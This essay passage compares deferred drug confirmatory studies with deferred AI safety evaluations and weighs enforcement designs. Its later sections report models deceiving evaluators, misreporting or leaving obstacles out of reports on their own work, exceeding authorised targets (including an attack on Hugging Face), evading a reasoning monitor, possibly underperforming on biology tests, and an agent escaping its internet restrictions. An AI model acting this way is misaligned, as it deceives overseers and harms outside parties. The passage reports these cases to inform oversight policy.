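The best source on more recent conditional authorisations is *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026), which followed 26 cancer medicines to the end of March 2025. By then, 14 were still conditional, 10 had become standard and two were off the market. These authorisations nominally last one year, but the median time to becoming standard or leaving the market was about four and a half years.

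According to their list of due dates, four of the 14 medicines that were still conditional had passed the last date for their obligations, one of them by three years. The four trials weren't necessarily late, because EMA may have been assessing the results or may have changed the obligations. Six of the ten medicines that became standard did so about 7 to 15 months after their last due date, though assessment took up part of that time. Passing the date didn't end sales of any of these six medicines or of the four that were still conditional.

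### How often Europe has ended an authorisation

Refusals are rare. By the end of 2023 the EU had granted 89 conditional authorisations, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*, by Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues, examined the 71 granted by November 2022 for products other than vaccines. Only three had left the market while still conditional, and only one, the cancer drug Lartruvo, left because it didn't work. Its confirmatory trial was due in January 2020, and its maker reported the first results a year early.

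EMA has taken a harder line in a few cases since then:

- Blenrep, for multiple myeloma: the committee advised against renewal because new data hadn't confirmed that the drug worked, and it stood by that advice when the company asked for a re-examination, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EMA confirms recommendation for non-renewal of authorisation of multiple myeloma medicine Blenrep*.
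- Adakveo, for sickle cell disease: EMA recommended revoking the authorisation after a phase III trial failed to confirm earlier results (Pink Sheet's *EMA Recommends Revoking EU Approval For Novartis’s Sickle Cell Disease Drug*).
- Ocaliva, for a chronic liver disease: the authorisation ended after a ruling by the EU's General Court (Pink Sheet's *Advanz Pharma’s Ocaliva Loses EU Conditional Marketing Authorization*).
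- Translarna, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy: EMA's committee repeatedly advised against renewal.

Even if this list is missing a few, refusals make up a small share of the 89 authorisations and a smaller share of renewal decisions, because each authorisation comes up for renewal every year.

Translarna shows how long a conditional authorisation can remain valid after its year has expired. The committee advised against renewal, and the European Medicines Agency reported in January 2024 that a re-examination had reached the same conclusion. The committee then reviewed more data, consulted a group of experts and again advised against renewal, as the agency's *EMA recommends non-renewal of authorisation of Duchenne muscular dystrophy medicine Translarna* describes. MedicalBrief reported that the committee later confirmed that opinion too, and the decision went to the Commission. Under the 2006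 rules, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* argues that conditional authorisations are supposed to be reversible but in practice barely are. Its example is Translarna, which was still on sale for more than €200,000 a year after further trials had failed to show that it worked.

Where the reasons are clear, EMA acted because the evidence was disappointing. Onsenal is the closest case to a withdrawal over missing evidence. Manellari and colleagues list unfulfilled obligations as the reason it left the market, but it had a different kind of authorisation, meant for medicines whose data may never be complete.

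Japan comes closer to an automatic consequence. It gives some regenerative medicines, such as treatments made from living cells, approval for a limited period. If the company hasn't won standard approval by then, the conditional approval lapses automatically, according to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine*. Lawmakers added the time limit to make companies more likely to finish their studies. To keep its approval, a company in Japan needs a regulator to agree that the drug has earned standard approval, while a late company in Europe needs only to file for renewal. Japan would still have to resist pressure to extend the period when a popular treatment's approval was about to lapse.

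### Paying less until the evidence arrives

A payer can put pressure on a company without taking its drug away from patients. In 2023 CMS, which runs Medicare, announced that it was working with FDA on a plan to pay less for drugs with accelerated approval until the companies produced confirmatory evidence. The plan applied to drugs covered by Medicare Part B, most of which are administered by doctors.

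In the model, a payment cut has much the same effect as a chance of expiry. If a company keeps two thirds of its yearly profit while its drug is unconfirmed, it does about as well by delaying the study as by finishing it, so a cut has to take more than a third of the profit to make finishing worthwhile. The percentage cut in price can be smaller, because the cost of making the drug doesn't fall with its price. If half the price is profit, a 20% price cut removes 40% of the profit.

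*Enhance the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, from the Schaeffer Center, a health policy center at the University of Southern California, accepts that such cuts may strengthen the incentive to finish studies. It warns that they could also restrict patients' access to drugs the FDA has judged worth having and make companies less interested in accelerated approval. It adds that Medicare's newer price limits can begin nine or 13 years after a drug's first approval, even if that approval was accelerated. The cuts could therefore reduce a company's revenue while its drug is unconfirmed, and the price limits could reduce it again later.

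Chelsee Jensen, who manages the list of drugs the Mayo Clinic uses, instead proposes capping the price at $150,000 to $200,000 a year until the drug receives full approval (*Price Caps During Accelerated Approval Would Help Address Financial Toxicity for Patients*, AJMC, 2025). She argues that a penalty paid to Medicare, or a lower Medicare payment, doesn't help patients and hospitals facing the full price. A hospital that treats many Medicare and Medicaid patients might have to offer the drug at a loss or not at all.

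Her cap would help with the most expensive drugs, but it gives makers of cheaper drugs no incentive to finish their studies. Aduhelm, at $56,000 a year, would have been well below the cap.

Both proposals would apply from the first day of sales, so nobody would have to settle the usual argument over whether a trial was late and whose fault it was. But a company exactly on schedule would get the same reduced price as one that had hardly started its trial. Cutting the price only after a missed deadline would be fairer to punctual companies, though companies would again ask for extensions.

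### What current AI laws require

The main AI laws set a much tighter deadline than drug law does, because they want the safety report by the time the model is released:

| Rule | When the report is due | Largest fine | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
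| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially changed frontier model | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Release, on much the same terms as California | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | State attorney general |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. A signatory sends its report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, so the public may not see it on the same day. A developer gets the extra 15 business days, about three weeks, only if it acts in good faith and has already sent the interim report. Before the code existed, Google took 34 days to publish its dangerous capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A signatory that took that long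 to send its report to the AI Office would miss even the extended deadline.

Under SB 53, a large developer must also follow its own published safety framework. California's attorney general can therefore sue over some promises that used to be voluntary, including a promise to run a test by a certain date. The developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

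Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which could help establish whether a developer ran the tests it reported. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, but a company that ignores it breaks no law.

None of the three laws in the table has an automatic consequence for a late report. The model stays available and the developer owes nothing until the Commission opens a case or an attorney general goes to court. A developer is also physically able to release a model without the report, whereas a company can't lawfully begin selling a drug without FDA's approval. The closest thing to an automatic rule in the EU code favors the developer, since the extra 15 days don't require an official's approval.

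By December 2026, the Commission had held its power to fine for four months, California's law was less than a year old, and New York's had not yet taken effect. It is too early to tell how readily the Commission or either state will act. FDA issued no fines over late safety studies for at least the first ten years it had the power to do so.

The size of the fine matters too. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from a model, and there is a 5% chance that an overdue test would force it to withdraw the model. Delaying the test by three months is then worth $15 million on average. If California treats the missing report as one violation, even a certain fine of $1 million wouldn't outweigh that gain. If the developer's yearly turnover is $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, and a 2.5% chance of paying it would be enough to offset the gain. The figures are invented, but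 they suggest that the EU's fines could work if companies believed they would be imposed, and that California would have to rely on embarrassment.

### Deciding whether a test is done

Any automatic rule for AI needs a way to tell whether the developer has met the deadline. The date a report arrives shows whether it was on time, but not whether it is any good.

A developer under time pressure could run a weak test, with too few attempts, poor tools or an old checkpoint, and report a reassuringly low score. The regulator or an outside tester should therefore specify before release which version of the model to test, how many attempts and tokens to allow, which tools to provide, and what the report must contain. A later spot check would discourage cheating. If an outside tester repeated part of the test and found a much higher score, the developer's test would be treated as if it had not been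 done.

Arguments about a report's quality will remain, and Europe's renewal rule offers a sensible way to handle them. A developer that submits its report on time could keep its access while the regulator reads it. But the regulator needs a deadline too. EMA's committee gets 90 days, which is more than half the time that GPT-5.5 spent in ChatGPT, so the deadline for reviewing an AI report would have to be more like two weeks.

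A developer can also complete a required test without passing it. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues note that the ovarian cancer drug rucaparib moved to a standard authorisation in Europe in November 2022, although its confirmatory trial hadn't shown that patients lived longer on it than on chemotherapy. A rule that lifts a restriction as soon as results arrive should specify what happens if they are bad.

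### Access capped until the results are out

A developer could release a model to a limited number of people and open it to everyone only after publishing its safety evaluation results. Delay would then cost the developer most of its sales. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily with Claude Mythos Preview. A law requiring this would need to cap the number of users even if the developer gave the release a label such as Google's "experimental".

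Counting customers could understate the number of users, because one business customer could build the model into an app with a million users of its own. The cap should therefore apply to end users, or to the total computing the developer uses to answer requests.

This design harms few existing users, because hardly anyone relies on the model yet. It instead harms people who would have benefited from earlier access, as a delayed approval harms patients waiting for a drug. It also protects less against deliberate misuse than against accidents, because one attacker among a thousand permitted users may be enough to cause harm. It can't work for a model with downloadable weights, since the first user can share copies with everyone else.

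Pressure to waive the cap would come mainly from competition. A developer whose rival has just released a better model will say that it can't wait three weeks for a virology test. But it could have started the test earlier, which the cap is meant to encourage.

### Permission that expires

The law could instead let a developer release a model widely but make the permission lapse if the test isn't finished by, say, day 60. This is closest to Japan's approach and gives the developer a strong incentive to finish the test. A yearly expiry like Europe's would come too late, because OpenAI has removed its recent main models from ChatGPT within about six months.

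Expiry does the most harm to users. By day 60, companies may have built products on the AI system, and other users may object to losing it, as some did with GPT-4o. A regulator about to switch off a service with millions of users would face strong pressure to grant more time. Developers would know this, and in the model, expecting an extension is what makes delay worthwhile for them.

A partial expiry would be more believable. On day 60 the developer could lose the right to sign up new customers, while existing ones kept the model for a fixed period. Pink Sheet reports that Ocaliva's seller planned something similar, supplying patients under special access schemes after the authorisation ended. The developer would still lose new business, but existing customers' products would not stop working overnight.

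### A deposit that the developer can lose

Under this design, the developer deposits money with an independent body on release day and gets it back when it delivers the test. If it misses the deadline, it loses the money. The regulator doesn't have to bring a case, and users lose nothing, so there would be less public pressure to excuse the developer.

The right amount is difficult to set. In the example above, a deposit would have to exceed $15 million to outweigh the benefit of a three-month delay. If the deposit is too small, a rich developer will pay it as the price of being late. If it is the same for everyone, it may keep small companies out while barely affecting the largest, so it should rise with revenue.

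A deposit that the developer loses all at once when the deadline passes gives it no reason to finish late. Taking a tenth of the deposit each week would be better, because a developer that finished in the second week would still keep most of the money.

A developer that could lose its deposit has a reason to argue in court that its report was good enough. If a court saw the forfeiture as a punishment, the developer might also claim a right to a jury trial, as companies have done over FDA fines. That claim would probably be weaker if the developer had agreed to the terms in a contract, but nobody has tested this.

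### A hold on the next release

The last design would stop a developer from releasing its next main model until it had finished the tests it promised for the current one. FDA had a similar chance to withhold approval from Sarepta, but it approved two more of the company's drugs.

A hold puts the developer in the position of a drug company before approval, because it earns nothing from the new model until it finishes the overdue test. Current users keep the models they already have. A developer that has planned properly would lose little, since a test like METR's usually takes one or two weeks.

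The hold has to apply to every unfinished test, including those not yet due. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1, so a test of GPT-5.1 with a 90-day deadline would not yet have been late, and a hold triggered only by lateness would not have delayed GPT-5.2.

Like a duty that passes to the successor, a hold would need an exception for safety fixes and a way to stop developers from calling a new model an update. It also wouldn't put pressure on a developer that isn't planning another model soon. A deposit works better in that case, and the two could be combined.

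A developer could try this without a new law by writing the hold into its own safety framework. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could then sue if the developer released its next model anyway.

### Extensions that still cost something

Some delays are nobody's fault, such as when equipment fails, an outside tester falls ill, or a test turns out to have a flaw that makes its results meaningless. A rule with no exceptions would punish developers for bad luck, and a government would probably drop it after the first embarrassing case.

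An extension can leave part of the penalty in place, though. In the drug example, a company with a 70% chance of a full extension gains $3 million by being a year late. If the extension let it keep only half its profit, because the payer cut the price or the regulator closed the drug to new patients, the same delay would cost it $32 million. Likewise, an AI developer with a good excuse could get two more weeks to finish a test, with access to its model capped during that time.

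## How far the comparison between drug studies and AI evaluations holds

People who want stricter rules for AI often point to drug regulation. Most are thinking of FDA approval, which comes before a drug goes on sale, and fewer have asked about the tests that come afterwards. Some differences between the two fields make it safer to postpone tests in AI than in medicine, and others make it riskier.

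### Who wants an FDA for AI, and who doesn't

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop had already looked to the FDA for ways to oversee foundation models, the large general models behind many AI products, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). They discuss approval gates and placing the burden of proof on the developer, an issue that helped decide Makena's case, in *An FDA for AI?*, a Tech Policy Press interview.

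The AI Now Institute, an American research group, is more cautious. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws lessons from the agency but does not present it as a model to follow. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more supportive of an approval system, but makes seven recommendations that it considers necessary before a regulator could approve or refuse the most advanced models.

Two groups write specifically about duties after release. Experts convened by the AI Now Institute recommended that developers keep records like those FDA requires. The institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* explains that such records would give regulators "legal hooks" for enforcement after a product's release. Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) concerns AI medical devices, which FDA already regulates. It argues that checks before sale are necessary but not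 sufficient, because an AI system's unpredictable behavior may take time to appear.

Several people who want an AI regulator prefer a model other than drug regulation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a release (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body funded by the industry and backed by the government, like the one that polices Wall Street brokers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens.

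TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, believes security comes from broad access to AI, not from barriers. His view has some merit, because defenders can use a capable model to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where a defense may take months to develop and distribute. Copying the FDA would also bring its main drawback, which is that people wait for products that would have helped them.

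### How long a test takes and what it costs

Drug trials are slow because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. A woman in Makena's trial took injections for up to 20 weeks before anyone knew when she would give birth, and more money could not have shortened the wait. But copies of an AI model can work on many tasks at once, so METR can finish an evaluation in as little as one to two weeks.

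Developers can also design new tests quickly. During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model facing a very hard task will go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model was released on September 3, reports results for two models.

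Testers rarely publish their costs, but a developer's prices put an upper limit on the cost of computing. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, ten attempts could cost no more than $40,000 in computing, not counting staff and the simulation itself. The true figure would probably be far lower, because in a long run the model mostly rereads earlier text, for which OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens.

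Hinton estimated that getting a drug approved by the FDA costs roughly a billion dollars, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). His figure covers everything up to approval, not just one study, but the cost gap between drug studies and AI evaluations is still very large.

When a test is fast and cheap, the best reason for deferring it disappears. The FDA defers children's studies because adults would otherwise wait years for a drug that trials have shown to work. Users who wait two weeks for an AI model lose much less, and often nobody has measured what they would have gained. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* criticizes AI policy for concentrating on risk and paying too little attention to whether systems do what their makers claim.

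A developer that defers a two-week test can still finish it soon after release, which makes deferral safer than it is in medicine. But a great many people can be exposed in that time. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions of users within about two weeks, and few drugs ever have that many.

Some AI tests take as long as drug studies. To find out whether a model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure, researchers can run a randomized trial with a harmless substitute for the real virus. Some of the novices use the model, and the others have only ordinary sources. Suppose 10% succeed without the model, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. They need about 200 people in each group. If the laboratory can take 20 people at a time, for two weeks each, the trial lasts 40 weeks. (The success rates and the laboratory are invented.)

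That is longer than GPT-5.5 spent in ChatGPT. A developer would have a good reason to defer such a trial, but most users might have moved to another model before the result arrived. The release could also weaken the trial's comparison, because novices in the comparison group could use the model at home, much as American women could get Makena without joining PROLONG. Deferring tests of this kind is at least as risky in AI as in medicine. The drug record is a good guide to what goes wrong.

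### Permission to release

The FDA can write later studies, with their dates, into a drug's approval. American law gives no agency that power over AI models, so a developer can release a model without being required to test it further. Deferring tests is therefore riskier in AI, since there may be no list of unfinished tests to check.

The US government can interfere with a release anyway. In June 2026, it revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, because of security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went to only a small set of American companies, apparently at the government's request. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a testing program the government called voluntary had become a licensing system in practice.

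Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He expected the government to refuse every request until it had a standard. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was brief, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9. But his complaint matters more for deferred tests than for releases, because officials can block a model on a general suspicion that it is dangerous, while requiring a test by a certain date means saying which test and what result would be acceptable.

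Hassabis wants developers to share each model with the new body for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. METR's evaluations would fit into 30 days, but the novice trial would not. A formal approval step would therefore leave some tests until after release, as FDA's does, and the regulator would need a way to make developers finish them.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

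### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On September 28 it announced that it had shelved the model because of results from the company's own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would rely on outside tools when doing so was unsafe.

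OpenAI had been trying to fix the opposite fault in earlier models, which sometimes gave up when a task became difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Because the tests came before release, OpenAI could act on the results without moving customers off the model or disrupting other companies' products. It kept the underlying model for further training. If the same results had arrived a month after release, OpenAI would have had to choose between withdrawing a flagship model from paying users and leaving it in use while training a replacement. It might well have withdrawn the model. But Makena's owner fought to keep its drug on sale after a failed trial, and a developer with a popular model would have some of the same reasons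 to find fault with the test.

OpenAI alone decided to shelve the model, and outsiders could not check how far it had fallen short. A few months earlier, Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, had objected to relying on the judgment of whoever runs a company. OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can act responsibly without a regulator, but it gives no assurance that other developers will, or that OpenAI will again.

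The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile resumed training its most capable systems, which it had paused after a separate incident, and had cut off their internet access. A drug company whose product fails a trial usually can't offer an improved one in seven weeks.

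It is less clear how much the new model had improved. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Without the shelved model's scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mostly fixed that problem or decided that a milder version was acceptable.

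### What outsiders can test

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it. Universities study approved drugs too, but they need patients, doctors and years of funding. Deferring a test should therefore be safer for AI than for drugs, because other people may find a problem before the developer finishes its own test.

Outsiders usually get the version with safeguards, though, so they may see the model refuse a task without learning whether it could have done it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that GPT-6 Astra's published cyber results came from a version with special access, not the standard product. OpenAI tightened the standard restrictions for GPT-6.2 Astra, and at launch it planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a small, separately approved group. Infobae reports that OpenAI's changes made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security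 work. In an internal test of recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but a researcher with an ordinary account could easily conclude that the newer model is worse at hacking.

Testing also takes money and computing power, which Hatheway points out are mostly in private hands. Public testing is therefore a good way to find out whether people can get around a model's safeguards, but a poor way to measure what the model could do without them, so the developer can't safely leave that measurement to the public.

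Researchers can test a model with downloadable weights much more thoroughly, because they can remove its safeguards themselves. Attackers can do the same.

### Whether the test measures the danger

A confirmatory drug trial measures what patients care about, such as how long they live, while a dangerous capability evaluation measures a stand-in for harm, such as answers about virology or success against a practice network. This stand-in resembles a surrogate endpoint, except that no confirmatory trial can follow, because it would be unethical to let people try to make a biological weapon to see whether the model helps. The closest match in drug law is the animal efficacy rule, under which the study in people can't be done until a real emergency occurs.

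Two tests of what looks like the same tendency can give different results. In the evaluation that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both results can be correct, since the situations differed and OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra on problems like those in its test. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's result would have been too optimistic. A developer that runs one test before release and defers another can't assume that both will give the same result.

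Outside testers also disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio's results were mixed. OpenAI's own results were slightly worse than before at one level of difficulty and slightly better at a higher one.

An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Many drug trials hide from patients and doctors who is getting the placebo, but that is to keep people's expectations from affecting the result. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Thezvi suspects that it recognized the biology tests and did worse on them as a result, whether deliberately or not. That would explain the conflicting scores, but so would differences in the questions testers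 asked, and the published results aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

These problems make deferral riskier in AI. A model's first round of tests may have missed the danger, whereas the drug comparison suggests that passing them rules out most of it and leaves later studies to fill in details. Running the same kind of test later won't help much if the model recognizes that one too. Records of how the released model behaves in ordinary use would be better evidence, which supports Paragon's case for checks after release. Those checks can add to tests before release but not replace them, because any harm after release would be real.

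### Taking a product back

FDA took four years to remove Makena after its trial failed, whereas an AI developer can switch off a model within a day if it runs on the developer's own computers. TechCentral describes the government's action against Fable as an overnight shutdown. Developers can also make smaller corrections, while a drug company can't alter the pills that patients already have at home. When early tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted attempts to get around its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed which requests the model would refuse.

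Deferring tests is safer for a hosted model than for a drug, provided somebody is willing to act on a bad result. Shutting down a hosted model is technically easy, but taking a product away from customers is much harder, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then brought it back.

Speed also helps only if somebody notices the problem. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That is fast by the standards of drug regulation, but an agent working at computer speed can do a lot in that time. This agent also wasn't on sale. Side effects in a drug trial fall on volunteers who agreed to the risk, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Some of the danger therefore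 comes before release, so a test completed by the release date may still be too late to prevent harm to outsiders.

Switching a model off doesn't undo what it has already helped someone do. An attacker still has the stolen data, and a novice still has the instructions. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that liability and insurance assume money can repair the harm afterwards, and that it can't repair a catastrophe. On that argument, being able to shut a model down quickly is a good reason to defer tests for modest harms, which a company can correct and pay for, but not tests for the worst ones.

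A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. A withdrawn drug eventually runs out or expires, but copies of a model can be kept indefinitely, and anyone who has one can remove its safeguards or train it further. Delaying safety tests is therefore riskier for these models than for drugs. A late test can still warn people to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model can find, but the developer has to test the model before the first download to keep a dangerous one from spreading.
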